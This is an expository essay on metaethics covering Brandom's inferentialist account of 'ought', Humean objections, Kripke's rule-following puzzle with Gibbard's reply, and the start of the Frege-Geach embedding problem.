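"It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is a good inference. Brandom, following the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, thinks it is good because of what "raining", "streets" and "wet" mean. Sellars called inferences like this material inferences. Another is the step from "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia" to "Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh". Many logicians would call the inference about rain incomplete and add the premise "if it is raining, the streets will be wet", so that the conclusion follows from the form of the argument alone. Brandom thinks the inference is already good without that premise.

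Brandom's main argument is that we can define formal validity using material inference, but not the other way round. An inference is good because of its logical form if it stays good however we replace its nonlogical words. "Rex is brown and Rex is a dog, so Rex is a dog" stays good whatever we put in place of "Rex", "brown" and "dog". But "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, so Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" becomes bad if we replace "west of" with "larger than". We can't carry out this test unless we can already tell good inferences from bad ones. The same method also works for vocabulary other than logic. We could keep theological words fixed, for example, and find out which inferences are good because of their theological form.

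According to Brandom, the word "if" lets us talk about inferences. People without the word could still infer wet streets from rain, let others do so, and object when someone inferred dry streets, but they could not state that one thing follows from the other. Once they have "if", they can state it, and others can disagree by pointing out that the streets in the old market have a roof over them. Brandom calls this making explicit what was implicit in what people did. This is a different sense of "express" from Ayer's, in which a boo expresses disapproval by venting it. In Brandom's sense, "if it is raining, the streets will be wet" expresses an inference the speaker accepts by putting it into words.

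### Umbrellas, neckties and gossip

Brandom applies this to three short examples of reasoning about what to do: (1) only my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it; (2) I work at a bank and am on my way there, so I shall wear a necktie; and (3) passing on this gossip would hurt someone and serve no purpose, so I shall keep it to myself. "Shall" marks the speaker's decision. Brandom reserves "will" for predictions, so a speaker who said "I will wear a necktie" would only be predicting what he was going to wear.

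The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a reason for acting combines a belief with a "pro-attitude" such as a desire. On his view, each of these inferences is missing a premise. The first needs "I want to stay dry", the second "bank employees have to wear neckties", and the third "it is wrong to hurt people to no purpose". Stricter followers of Hume would say that the second and third are incomplete even with these premises, because the speaker might not care about the bank's rules or about doing wrong. Brandom thinks all three inferences are complete without any added premise.

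The obvious argument against him is that I would have no reason to open my umbrella if I wanted to get wet, as Gene Kelly does when he sings and dances in the rain. So the inference must have relied on my wanting to stay dry. Brandom answers with an example about a match:

1. If I strike this dry, well-made match, it will light.
2. If I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't light.
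3. If there is such a field but the match is in a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic fields, it will light.
4. If all this is so and someone has pumped the oxygen out of the room, it won't light.

Each new premise reverses the conclusion, and we could keep adding more. But the first inference was still a good one, and it did not contain a hidden premise about electromagnetic fields. In formal logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add others, a property called monotonicity. Brandom thinks almost no reasoning outside mathematics and fundamental physics has this property. Doctors, for example, constantly draw reasonable conclusions that one more test result would overturn.

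Adding "other things being equal" to the match inference signals that further premises could overturn it, without preventing them from doing so. Brandom has no objection to the phrase, but he doesn't think it stands for a list of premises that we could write out. The list would be endless, and we don't know in advance what belongs on it. Replacing the list with "unless something interferes" would make the conclusion trivial, because the match lighting and the match failing to light would both be consistent with it.

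Wanting to get wet would overturn the inference about the umbrella, just as the electromagnetic field would overturn the earlier inference. But this does not show that the umbrella inference had a premise about wanting to stay dry.

### Whom the reasons bind

If "I want to stay dry" and "it is wrong to hurt people to no purpose" aren't missing premises, they must have some other use. Brandom thinks they let a speaker say that certain practical inferences are good, just as "if" does for inferences about facts. This is his central claim about "ought", and he extends it to other normative words and to "prefer".

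Anyone who asserts one of these sentences endorses a whole pattern of inferences. If Nora thinks it makes sense for me to open my umbrella because nothing else will keep me dry, she will also think it makes sense for me to stand under an awning or stay in the car when only that will keep me dry. By treating all these inferences as good for me, she attributes to me a preference for staying dry. The necktie inference belongs to a different pattern. The rule about neckties gives a bank employee no reason to comb his hair or leave his clown costume at home, though the bank may have other rules that do.

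| Reasoning | What makes it explicit | For whom the inference is good | What would release someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it | "I want to stay dry" | Anyone with this preference | Wanting to get wet |
| I work at a bank, so I shall wear a necktie | "Bank employees have to wear neckties" | Anyone who works at a bank, whatever he wants | Leaving the bank |
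| This gossip would hurt someone to no purpose, so I shall not repeat it | "It is wrong to hurt people to no purpose" | Everyone | No change of job or desire |

The person keeping score judges whether someone works at a bank. Suppose a small lender became a bank overnight and nobody told the clerk. Nora, who read about the change in the newspaper, can think he has a good reason to wear a necktie, although he is in no position to see it. This lets Brandom answer a question that caused trouble for Gibbard, about whose information matters when we think about what someone ought to do. Nora can reason from what she believes about the clerk or from what he believes about himself, and "he ought to wear a necktie" can make either line of reasoning explicit.

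Brandom thinks that Humeans and Kantians each recognise too few of these patterns. Humeans try to reduce every reason to the kind given for opening the umbrella, while Kantians think that a desire gives no reason unless some obligation supports it. Brandom accepts all three patterns and doesn't claim that they are the only ones.

The necktie example raises a difficulty. Brandom says that to think there is such a rule just is to endorse the inferences that go with it. But an anthropologist who reports that whistling after dark is wrong in a certain village thinks there is a rule, and she doesn't think it gives her, or perhaps anyone, a good reason not to whistle. Brandom allows that we can attribute reasons to people without thinking them good reasons. That describes the anthropologist well enough, but then she is only recording which inferences the villagers endorse, and an account of normative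 claims has to be about endorsing an inference oneself.

### "Shall" and "should"

When Nora says "I shall open my umbrella", she acknowledges her own practical commitment. When she says of someone else "he should open his umbrella", she attributes to him a commitment to reasoning that leads to opening it, whether or not he has made up his mind. Brandom compares this to the difference between first-person and third-person speech. A competent agent acts on a commitment she acknowledges when conditions are favourable, but attributing a commitment to someone else need not lead her to do anything.

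People can also take the third-person view of themselves. The man who decided in the morning to stop drinking and pours himself a whisky that evening may say "I should stop" and mean it. He attributes to himself the same commitment that his wife attributes to him. But this doesn't affect him as acknowledging the commitment would, and Brandom thinks weakness of will consists in this gap between "I should" and an "I shall" that leads to action. He finds it no more mysterious than people sometimes making claims that can't both be true. The same account covers the woman who thinks she ought to give to charity but never plans to, a hard case for Gibbard. Brandom can say she attributes the commitment to herself without acknowledging it.

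The shopper who picks one of two identical tins is in the opposite position. She can say "I shall take this one", but she has no grounds for saying "I should take this one". Davidson held that anyone who acts with a certain intention acts for a reason. Brandom disagrees, because people can take on practical commitments without having reasons for them, just as they can hold beliefs without reasons. He distinguishes acting intentionally, as the shopper does, from acting with reasons and acting for reasons. Acting with reasons requires being entitled to the commitment, and acting for reasons requires having reached it through proper reasoning. A man who gives to a beggar to impress his date may have had a good reason to give without acting for that reason.

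The gap between "should" and "shall" can't be too wide, though. If a man said every day for forty years that he should stop drinking, and it never made him hesitate over a glass or feel bad about one, we would start to doubt that he believed it. Brandom comes close to this when he says we credit people with practical commitments only if most of what they do makes sense given their reasons. But this is a condition on being an agent in general, and it doesn't specify how much difference a particular "I should" has to make.

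### Endorsing an inference instead of making a plan

On Gibbard's view, someone who thinks that Caesar should have stayed at home has a plan for being Caesar. On Brandom's view, she endorses an inference for Caesar to draw, from "there are men with knives at the Senate" to "I shall stay at home". She doesn't have to imagine being Caesar, let alone decide what to do if she turns out to be him. For the same reason, Brandom doesn't face Ridge's objection that nobody plans to be the United States. A person who says that the country should pass a petrol tax thinks that certain facts about pollution are a good reason for the country to pass one. Countries can take on commitments, since they sign treaties and face complaints from other countries when they break them. Brandom can also easily describe Jay's view about the antidote, since Jay endorses one inference for the puppy's owner and another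 for the kitten's owner.

But "you ought to leave" does not mention any inference, and the speaker may not have a particular one in mind. Chrisman's version of the theory, in *Inferentialism as an Alternative to Expressivism*, deals with this. He thinks the speaker commits herself to the existence of facts that would justify leaving. She also licenses her listener to leave once they agree that those facts obtain. She can't then criticise him for leaving, and if he asks, she may have to explain why the facts justify it.

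Chrisman compares this with stating the rules of a game. A visitor watching a chess tournament may say "white always moves first" to describe what the players do. The person who invented chess could use the same words to lay down a rule, and a teacher can use them to pass the rule on. We usually use "ought" to give advice that is weaker than a rule. When a chess teacher tells her pupil "you ought to open some lines" because his opponent is behind in development, she endorses the step from that fact to the move. The pupil can reasonably ask how opening lines would help him win.

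Brandom holds that people endorse inferences by drawing them, accepting them from others and objecting to bad ones. They judge that one ought to draw an inference only later, when they have the words for it. This is his answer to a problem like Gibbard's: endorsing an inference seems to involve judging that one ought to draw it, just as ruling out a preference seemed to involve judging it mistaken. His answer leaves open whether anyone could describe drawing, accepting and objecting to inferences without normative words.

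### Would a Humean still insist on the desire?

Many philosophers still hold the view of motivation that Brandom rejects. Sinhababu (2009) defends a version on which nobody acts without a desire, and reasoning can change what a person wants only if some desire is among its premises. On this view, the man who keeps the gossip to himself must already want something, such as for people not to suffer needlessly.

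Brandom's match example does not refute the claim about action, because it concerns what makes an inference good and leaves open what has to be true of a person before she acts on one. Brandom is right that "If I strike this match, it will light" needn't mention oxygen, but the match still won't light without oxygen. Wanting to stay dry could be similar, since the reasoning might not mention this desire and yet move only people who have it.

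The claim about premises is harder to defend. Suppose we add "I want to stay dry" to the reasoning about the umbrella. The speaker still has to get from her desire and her belief to a decision, and further premises could overturn this step too. For example, she might want even more to go unnoticed, and her umbrella might be the only yellow one in town. If the Humean asks for another premise to support the new step, he will have to ask for yet another to support the next. Lewis Carroll made the same point about logic in 1895, in a story about a tortoise who accepts every premise Achilles offers him but never draws the conclusion. So at some point people have to draw a practical inference without a premise that says they may.

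A Humean can accept this and reply that the step from an end to the means is special. Someone who wants to stay dry above all, knows that only her umbrella will keep her dry, and sees no reason to open it seems confused. Someone who knows that the gossip would hurt a neighbour and sees no reason to keep quiet seems callous, but he may not be confused. The Humean concludes that only the first person has made a mistake in reasoning. Brandom's account shows that people who say the callous man has a reason to keep quiet are endorsing an inference for him that he doesn't endorse for himself, but it doesn't show that the Humean is wrong.

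Brandom says the inference about the umbrella fails if the speaker wants to get wet, but it also seems to fail if she doesn't mind either way. He could treat "I don't mind getting wet" as another premise that would defeat the inference. The Humean will answer that the inference is then good only for people who do mind, which is what he claimed originally. They agree about who should open an umbrella, but the Humean thinks the preference makes the inference good, while Brandom thinks having the preference just consists in being someone for whom such inferences are good.

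Part of the answer depends on what a preference is. *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* (Brandom, 2011) discusses the definition used in economics, on which a person's preferences are whatever her choices reveal. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. On this definition, her choices reveal no consistent ranking, so she has no preferences among the three drinks, which isn't irrational. A smoker who says he would rather be healthy can't be weak-willed either, because his choices show that he prefers to smoke.

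The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to avoid these results. He counted what people say they prefer as well as what they choose, and held that only preferences that survive experience and reflection give reasons. Brandom approves of both changes but thinks they don't fit Gauthier's view that our ends can't be rationally assessed. People who can state their preferences and revise them in light of other preferences are treating some ends as worth pursuing, which Brandom calls endorsing an end. He borrows Anscombe's observation that "I just wanted to, that's all" does not give a reason for anything. So a Humean who means by "desire" only a disposition to choose can explain what people do but will struggle to say what gives them reason to do it. A Humean who means something that people can defend and criticise has moved closer to Brandom's view.

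### Does the account cover every "ought"?

Christine Tiefensee, a philosopher who accepts most of this approach, has two doubts about how Brandom applies it to "ought". One, from *Metasemantics for the Relaxed*, is that "if" already seems able to make practical inferences explicit. An uncle who says "if spending more time with my nephews makes them happy, then I shall spend more time with them" has stated the practical inference he accepts without using "ought". Brandom could reply that "I shall" is useful only to the uncle. His sister can't decide for him, but she can say that he ought to see the boys more often, and she may want to say the same about uncles in general.

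Tiefensee also mentions sentences such as "the match ought to light if struck", where nobody is deciding anything. Brandom's natural reply is that the speaker endorses the inference from striking to lighting while allowing that something may interfere. This fits his own example well. But if so, "ought" is not specifically a word for practical reasoning, and "you ought to keep your promise" must be practical because the inference ends in an action.

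Tiefensee prefers another of Chrisman's proposals, on which "ought" works more like "might" or "probably". "I ought to see my nephews" presents my seeing them as common to the best possible worlds. "Best" still needs explaining, and Tiefensee suggests that evaluative words such as "good" work like the theoretical words of science. "I dropped the pen, so it will fall" was a good inference before anyone had heard of gravity. Physicists introduced "gravity" as part of a theory that explains why such inferences are good. Similarly, "babysitting the boys will help my sister, so I shall babysit them" is a good inference, and "helping my sister is morally good" explains why. Moral theories are supposed to separate inferences like this from bad ones, such as "taking the money will harm others but benefit me, so I shall take it". The comparison is helpful, but a moral theorist can check her theory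 only against other judgments about which actions are justified, whereas a physicist can check hers against where the pen lands.

People also say that someone ought to be ashamed, or ought to believe what the doctor told him. Brown (2025), in *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology*, notes that Brandom's practical commitments are intentions and that nobody can simply intend to feel shame or to believe something. Gibbard's plans for what to feel had much the same problem. Chrisman's version avoids it because a licence can cover thoughts and feelings as well as actions. A teacher who tells a novice "you shouldn't worry" after she has lost her queen can't then criticise her for staying calm.

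### Thinking that one ought

So far this account has mostly covered what people say, but a man can lie awake thinking that he ought to apologise and never tell anyone. Chrisman insists that the commitments he describes are public standings, not states of mind. A politician who says that everyone ought to pay their taxes is committed to that claim even if he doesn't believe it, and journalists can still question him about his offshore account. That seems right about the politician, but it doesn't explain what is going on in the man who lies awake.

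Brown considers how inferentialists could explain what a moral belief is. They could say that a belief is just whatever a sincere assertion expresses, so moral beliefs are beliefs like any others. But most expressivists now accept this too, and it doesn't explain what having such a belief consists in. Chrisman suggests that a person believes she ought to do something when attributing that belief to her makes the best sense of what she does, thinks and feels. Brown replies that theories of this kind normally tell beliefs apart by what they represent. Inferentialists deny that moral beliefs represent moral facts, so they need another way to tell one moral belief from another.

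Another possibility is that believing one ought to do something is being disposed to say so sincerely. Brown borrows two kinds of counterexample from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus. A manager may sincerely say that women ought to have the same chances as men, yet pass over every woman who applies for promotion, so he may be wrong about what he believes. Someone may also have a belief before she is ready to state it. If a friend asks why she stopped visiting her father, she may have to think for a while before she discovers that she believes he ought to apologise first.

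In both examples, behaviour is better evidence of the belief than speech is. Brown therefore thinks inferentialists should explain moral beliefs by how those beliefs guide actions and feelings. A man feels guilty because he thinks he has done wrong, or resentful because he thinks someone else has. A woman stops buying milk partly because she thinks if killing animals for food is wrong, then so is giving money to businesses that depend on it. If moral beliefs guide people in this way and don't represent moral facts, inferentialists have the same account of moral thought as expressivists, and can no longer claim to avoid the expressivist's complicated psychology.

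Brown goes further and asks why inferentialists need public commitments at all. An additional system of permissions and entitlements looks unnecessary if moral language can be explained by states of mind that guide action and stand in logical relations to each other. If inferentialists can explain how such states stand in logical relations, expressivists can use the same explanation to address their own difficulties with sentences containing "if". Brown admits that he hasn't given that explanation for either side. He doesn't think the argument refutes inferentialism, and he expects the best theory to combine parts of both views.

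Some inferentialists have already moved in this direction. Brown describes the theory of Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder, on which we understand "wrong" when we know that calling an act wrong entitles us to disapprove of it, and vice versa. They give similar rules for "not". Mark Warren holds that when someone says one ought to keep promises, we may infer that she favours keeping them and is committed to feeling guilty if she breaks one. Both theories make attitudes part of what the moral word means, so only their order of explanation clearly distinguishes them from expressivism.

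Chrisman would reply that language explains the content of our thoughts, if either explains the other, so the existence of a guiding state of mind doesn't make the public practice redundant. The addict's craving supports this view. It guides what the addict does and how he feels, but it isn't a thought about what he ought to do. He would offer reasons for thinking he ought to stop, and would feel some pressure to change his mind if they turned out to be bad ones, whereas he needs no reasons for the craving. But an expressivist can say that this responsiveness to reasons is itself a feature of his state of mind, and that he could have it without ever having discussed the matter with anyone. Brown grants that the dispute may come down to whether thought or language comes first.

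Brown's proposal also brings back the problem about Caesar. The thought that Caesar should have stayed at home can't guide Caesar, and it hardly guides the person who has it. Brown says that beliefs about what other people should do need a broader account than simple motivation, and that they probably have some guiding role. A historian who has the thought may feel a little exasperated with Caesar, but she could also feel nothing and still have it. If a colleague disputed the claim, she would defend it by pointing to the soothsayer's warning and Calpurnia's dream, and that is much easier to describe in Brandom's terms than as a way of being guided.

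## Can dispositions yield norms, or does the explanation already rely on norms?

Brandom explains "ought" by the inferences people endorse, and Gibbard explains it by their plans. Both explanations involve things that can go right or wrong, since an inference can be bad and one plan can conflict with another. On the strictest reading of "fully explained", expressivists would also have to describe endorsing and planning as dispositions, without using any normative words. A puzzle about addition suggests that they can't do this.

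### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke found the puzzle in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. He claims that she meant a different function, "quus":

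- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits plus and quus equally well, so what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus?

We might answer that she was disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. Kripke has two objections. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and we can define a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. Suppose when she is tired she forgets to carry and writes 115. If she meant whatever function fits her dispositions, then 115 was the right answer for her, and she didn't make a mistake. Kripke concludes that what she means by "plus" determines what she should answer, which may not be what she will answer.

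We can't explain what she means by appealing to the function she would follow if she lived long enough and never made a mistake. We would already need to know that she meant plus to know what counts as a mistake.

The objection about finite dispositions is the weaker of the two. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, points out that we also say clocks and computers are disposed to go on indefinitely, although they all break down eventually. The objection about mistakes applies to clocks too, because a clock runs slow only relative to the time it is supposed to show.

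This matters for expressivism because attitudes have contents, just as words have meanings. Suppose a man has always returned the books he borrowed, but keeps a novel after the friend who lent it moves to Peru. He has broken his own norm if he accepts that people ought to return what they borrow, but not if he accepts that they ought to return it unless the lender has moved abroad. His disposition to keep the novel is compatible with his accepting either norm. His other dispositions, such as whether he feels guilty when he sees the novel on the shelf, give us some evidence of which he accepts. But people also feel guilty about things they don't think wrong, so we would need to know whether his guilt matches his norms or is itself a mistake.

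### The regress and the gerrymander

Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that two simple accounts of following a rule fail. On one account, a person follows a rule by having it in mind and applying it. But she could apply it in more than one way. In an example from Hattiangadi's *Making it Implicit* (2003), someone takes the rule for "green" to cover green things until tomorrow and blue things after that. To exclude this interpretation, she would need a second rule for applying the first, which she could also misinterpret. Carroll's tortoise creates the same kind of regress when it keeps asking for another premise. Brandom concludes that people must be able to act correctly without consulting a rule, so some norms must be implicit in what they do.

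On the other account, an implicit norm is just a regularity in behaviour. Brandom's reply is called the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil learning to count in twos who writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. His teacher says he has gone wrong, but his behaviour is still regular, because he adds two up to 1000 and four after that. Any behaviour fits many regularities, and whatever the pupil does next will continue one of them. We can say that he has broken the pattern only if we know which pattern he was supposed to follow. We could use his dispositions to predict which numbers he will write, but if they also determined which numbers were right, he could never make a mistake.

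Perhaps the pupil is wrong because everyone else writes 1002. Fossen explains in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism* that Brandom also rejects this answer, because it allows for mistakes by individuals but not by whole communities. That is acceptable for some norms. If everyone in a village greets visitors with the left hand, that is the correct way to greet visitors there. But the villagers can all agree that a bridge is safe and be wrong. They can also all agree that they may keep slaves, and we want to be able to say that they are wrong about that too.

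Brandom therefore describes what people do in terms of commitment and entitlement, and doesn't try to replace these words with non-normative ones. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, interprets Brandom as trying to say what people must do to count as talking and thinking, without assuming that their words already mean something. If Brandom succeeds, he has explained meaning in terms of norms, but he still hasn't given the explanation of norms in non-normative terms that the strict reading demanded.

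According to Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, there were no commitments or entitlements before creatures began to treat one another as committed and entitled. Unlike facts about the stars, facts about who was committed to what did not already exist for people to discover. But "treating someone as committed" is still a normative description unless we can say what such treatment consists in.

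### Can punishment create a norm?

The most natural suggestion is that to treat an action as wrong is to punish it. Lauer describes John Haugeland's thought experiment about creatures that can't yet think or speak. They tend to imitate each other, and they reward conformity and discourage anything unusual. Over time they begin to behave alike, and their shared habits persist because newcomers who depart from them suffer for it. Brandom tells a similar story about early hominids who beat each other with sticks.

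This explains how a group could develop stable customs without anyone intending it, and how one member could fail to conform. But it doesn't allow for the whole group being wrong. Lauer also points out that a flock of hens maintains its pecking order in much the same way.

Hattiangadi argues that the gerrymandering objection also applies to punishment. In her example, John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma later punishes him. She might be punishing him for breaking a commitment to say "that's not blue", or for breaking some stranger commitment that differs only in cases that haven't come up yet. Her past punishments fit both. We can't settle this by asking what she had in mind, because creatures like her were supposed to have norms before they could think. And if we allow that she has a rule in mind, we have to ask what makes her application of it correct, which restarts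 the regress.

A simpler problem is that people can punish the wrong person. A referee may send off a player who did nothing. If a foul is whatever referees punish, this player committed one. If we add that the referee must punish correctly, we still have to explain "correctly". We could say that a referee is wrong if other people are disposed to punish him, but they can make mistakes too.

Brandom answers that some punishments change what a person is entitled to do. Suppose a library suspends a borrower who returned a book late. A librarian could still hand her a book, but he would be making a mistake. We can't describe this punishment without saying what she may and may not do. Once we allow punishments like this, Brandom says, it can be "norms all the way down". This answers the objection, but it loses the advantage of starting with beatings, which anyone could recognise without knowing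 what was correct.

Brandom treats the story about physical punishment as an optional addition to his theory. Hattiangadi replies that he can't take norms as basic and also claim to have solved Wittgenstein's problem, since he set out to show how a practice could contain norms before anyone could state them. She concludes that philosophers should look again at dispositions, which she thinks Brandom dismissed too quickly.

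### Is the circle harmless?

If Brandom explains norms by people's attitudes and then says that only correct attitudes count, he seems to be arguing in a circle. Gideon Rosen compared this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if someone correctly attributes it to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't help anyone identify a Vermeer.

Kiesselbach defends Brandom with an example about money. A dollar note is valuable because many people are disposed to give goods for it, and each of them has reason to accept it because it is valuable. Once enough people trade in this way, one of them can misjudge what a note or a house is worth. Nobody has to punish him, since he loses money and the people he trades with are glad of his mistake. People's attitudes towards the note support each other in a circle, but Kiesselbach thinks we can describe them without circular reasoning.

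He then applies the example to the theorist. Suppose an economist says a note is worth one loaf of bread in a market where everyone else thinks it is worth two. The other traders will rush to buy her notes for a loaf each. If she was sincere, she should be happy to sell, and she can't refuse by saying she was only describing the market. Her claim expresses the same kind of attitude as theirs.

Kiesselbach thinks claims about meaning work the same way. If you order water and a waiter brings you tea, you might tell him that in restaurants "water" means plain water. You would be showing him how you use the word and getting him to use it that way too, at least with you. On this view, when Brandom writes that a speaker is committed to something, he is taking part in the practice and expressing his own attitudes, not reporting a further fact that his theory has failed to explain. This fits Brandom's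 (2018) general claim that people who use normative words are not describing how the world is.

Lauer defends Brandom in a similar way, by distinguishing what we can see from inside a practice from what we can see from outside it. Nora thinks the bank clerk is committed to wearing a necktie, although he doesn't know that his employer has become a bank. She distinguishes what he takes himself to be committed to from what he is really committed to, and in principle anyone could draw this distinction about everyone, including herself. An observer who merely records people's attitudes will find only that Nora and the clerk disagree. To say that she is right, the observer has to join the practice and rely on his own beliefs about the bank. Lauer compares him to someone on a diving platform, who can see patterns in the pool that the swimmers can't, but who can't swim while he is up there.

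This defence explains why we needn't think of norms as mysterious objects that Brandom has failed to account for. But Kiesselbach concedes that it changes Brandom's project from explaining how anyone can be bound by a norm to clarifying what people are doing when they say that someone is bound by one.

The comparison with money also suits some norms better than others. Traders want to agree on prices and speakers want to agree on meanings, so agreement is a sign of success for both. Kiesselbach imagines a whole community that suddenly starts to call tea "water" in restaurants. We could say that they are all mistaken or that the word has a new meaning, and he thinks there is little point in arguing about which. But if a whole community comes to believe that it may enslave its prisoners, someone who says that it ought not to isn't trying to make communication run more smoothly, and it matters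 a great deal whether the others are wrong or just mean something different by "may".

### Plans for using words

Gibbard accepts Kripke's conclusion that meaning concerns what a person should say, and builds a theory on it. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), a talk that preceded his book *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), he proposes that "means" is itself a normative word. To say that a woman means addition by "plus" is to say something about which sentences containing "plus" she ought to accept. Since Gibbard thinks that ought-judgments are plans, a person who says this about her is planning which of those sentences to accept if he is in her position. On this view, she made a mistake when she was tired and wrote 115, because the plan for someone in her position is to accept 125.

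Her dispositions still matter, because the plan is based on them. Gibbard compares this to rain, which can make it true that you ought to take an umbrella, although "it is raining" doesn't mean that you ought to take one. Two people might know everything about her dispositions and still disagree about what she means, just as people who agree on all the facts can disagree about what is good.

Gibbard's main example comes from physics. In Newton's theory, an object's mass is constant, so these two formulas are equivalent:

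- force = mass × acceleration
- force = rate of change of momentum

In Einstein's theory, as Gibbard presents it, mass increases with speed, so the formulas are no longer equivalent and would define different quantities. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought there was no fact of the matter about which of these quantities a French physicist meant by "masse" in 1880. Gibbard thinks that people who disagree about what the physicist meant disagree about which sentences the physicist ought to accept if given Einstein's evidence.

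But which sentences a person ought to accept also depends on her evidence, so Gibbard needs to separate the contribution of meaning. He uses a device from Carnap. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Let T(phlogiston) stand for everything their theory said about it. We reject the theory, but we can all accept this sentence:

If there is an x such that T(x), then T(phlogiston).

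The sentence "If anything does what the theory says phlogiston does, then phlogiston does it" tells us what "phlogiston" means without telling us whether phlogiston exists. For Gibbard, a person's word means phlogiston if, roughly, she ought to accept this sentence whatever her evidence is. Such definitions rely on words that already have meanings, so some words must get their meanings in another way. Gibbard suggests that these are logical words such as "if" and words tied closely to experience, such as "dog", but he admits he hasn't worked this part out.

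The theory also applies to itself. Gibbard's claim that "ought" expresses plans is a claim about what a word means, so by his own account it expresses a plan for using the word. The plan is to accept "I ought not to kick that dog" exactly when one adopts the plan not to kick it. This is circular but not inconsistent. We can understand anyone who rejects the theory as having a different plan for using "ought".

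However, the circle limits what the theory can explain. Gibbard thinks we could describe in non-normative terms the state of mind of someone who believes an act is warranted, including her strong tendency to do it. But he also holds that we make a normative claim when we say that someone in this state means "warranted" by her word. He adds that some non-naturalists, who think that normative concepts can't be defined in scientific terms, could accept his whole position. This is awkward for expressivists, whose theory was supposed to explain something that non-naturalists leave unexplained.

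### Whose plans?

Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, a review of Gibbard's book, argues that because people who make plans also make mistakes in arithmetic, Gibbard has to rely on the plans of an ideal person. This person would reason perfectly, have unlimited information, and be able to put herself exactly in someone else's position. Morton objects that no real person can make such plans. We can only guess what the ideal person would plan, and a guess is a belief, which may be true or false. If so, the judgment that someone ought to accept 125 as the answer doesn't express a plan, and the theory is no longer expressivist.

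Gibbard could reply that we make plans with the knowledge we have and revise them when we learn more. A colleague who says that the tired woman should have written 125 has done the sum himself and isn't speculating about a superhuman planner. This reply seems right about ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't cover mistakes that no human could ever detect.

Morton gives an example of such a mistake. Suppose that when we add certain enormous numbers, a quirk of the human brain makes everyone's total 17 too high, and the same quirk affects every proof we could use to check it. Gibbard would like to say the lower total is correct because it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. But Kripke's sceptic can ask what we mean by "follows". Perhaps we mean "schmonsequence", Morton's name for a slightly different relation under which the axioms yield the higher total. If the correct answer is the one we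 would plan to accept after the most careful reflection, the higher total is correct. If it is instead what really follows from the axioms, it doesn't depend on anyone's plans.

It also sometimes seems wrong to insist on a definite answer. Morton imagines a clever fourteen-year-old who has just had a quick introduction to ω, the first infinite ordinal number. When asked whether ω + 7 is different from ω + 12, she says no, because she thinks of ω simply as infinity. She is wrong by the usual definition, but Morton doubts that anything makes it true that she had already learned the usual concept and misapplied it. Gibbard can accommodate this if he accepts that our plans for being in her position may not settle which concept she had.

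Morton proposes to save part of the theory by dividing each normative judgment into two parts, as in Ridge's account of what groups ought to do. The judgment combines a practical attitude, the endorsement of an ideal point of view, with an ordinary belief that someone with that point of view would plan a certain act. Morton's proposal allows for undetectable mistakes, since the belief may be false. But it relies on the notion of perfect reasoning, which is as normative as the "ought" it helps to explain.

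### What the explanation can leave out

Kiesselbach imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle on Earth and can predict everything people will say. The Martian could predict that Nora will tell her brother he ought to apologise, and that he will blush. But even a complete set of such predictions would not show whether Nora was right, or whether she had used "ought" correctly. The strict reading therefore fails, because dispositions alone could explain why people say "ought", but not what would make a use of it mistaken.

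But dispositions may still be the only things in the world that make words meaningful. Gibbard allows that a word's meaning might consist in certain dispositions of the people who use it, much as water is H2O. If Hattiangadi is right that dispositions deserve another look, scientists might one day identify the ones that constitute meaning. To know they had found the right ones, though, they would have to judge which of people's answers were mistakes, which they couldn't do without normative words.

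The more generous reading allowed attitudes that carry their own demands of consistency, such as the intention to be in Paris at noon. But Kripke's argument makes it hard to identify a person's intention in terms of dispositions. Gibbard also now holds that calling someone's state of mind contradictory is making a normative claim. So an expressivist who explains "ought" by plans that must be consistent is already using normative words, and this reading becomes a version of the third.

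The third reading is still defensible. It lets the explanation use normative words, as long as the explanation doesn't appeal to norms that exist independently of what people do and think. Brandom and Gibbard can both meet this condition. Both can also explain what people do with the word "ought" and what they gain from having it, but only to someone who already treats some answers as right and others as wrong.

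## What does "ought" mean after "if", where nobody is endorsing anything?

People often use "ought" without planning or endorsing anything. A woman who says "if I ought to take my umbrella, it is raining" hasn't decided to take it, and she isn't advising anyone else to take theirs. In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle each argued that sentences like this count against expressivism and related theories. Philosophers call this the embedding problem. They also call it the Frege-Geach problem, because Geach took the idea behind it from the logician Gottlob Frege.

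A short argument shows what is wrong:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

This is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Suppose "wrong" gets its meaning from being used to condemn things. Someone who asserts the first line condemns lying, but someone can assert the second line while thinking that lying is fine. So "wrong" seems to mean different things in the two lines, and the argument depends on an ambiguity. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to concluding that Barclays lies beside a river because Barclays is a bank and rivers have banks.

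Geach was attacking Hare's claim that to call a thing good is to commend it. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, explains that Geach also gave reasons to think "good" has the same meaning wherever it occurs. Otherwise "this is good" wouldn't answer the question "is this good?", and it wouldn't contradict "this is not good".

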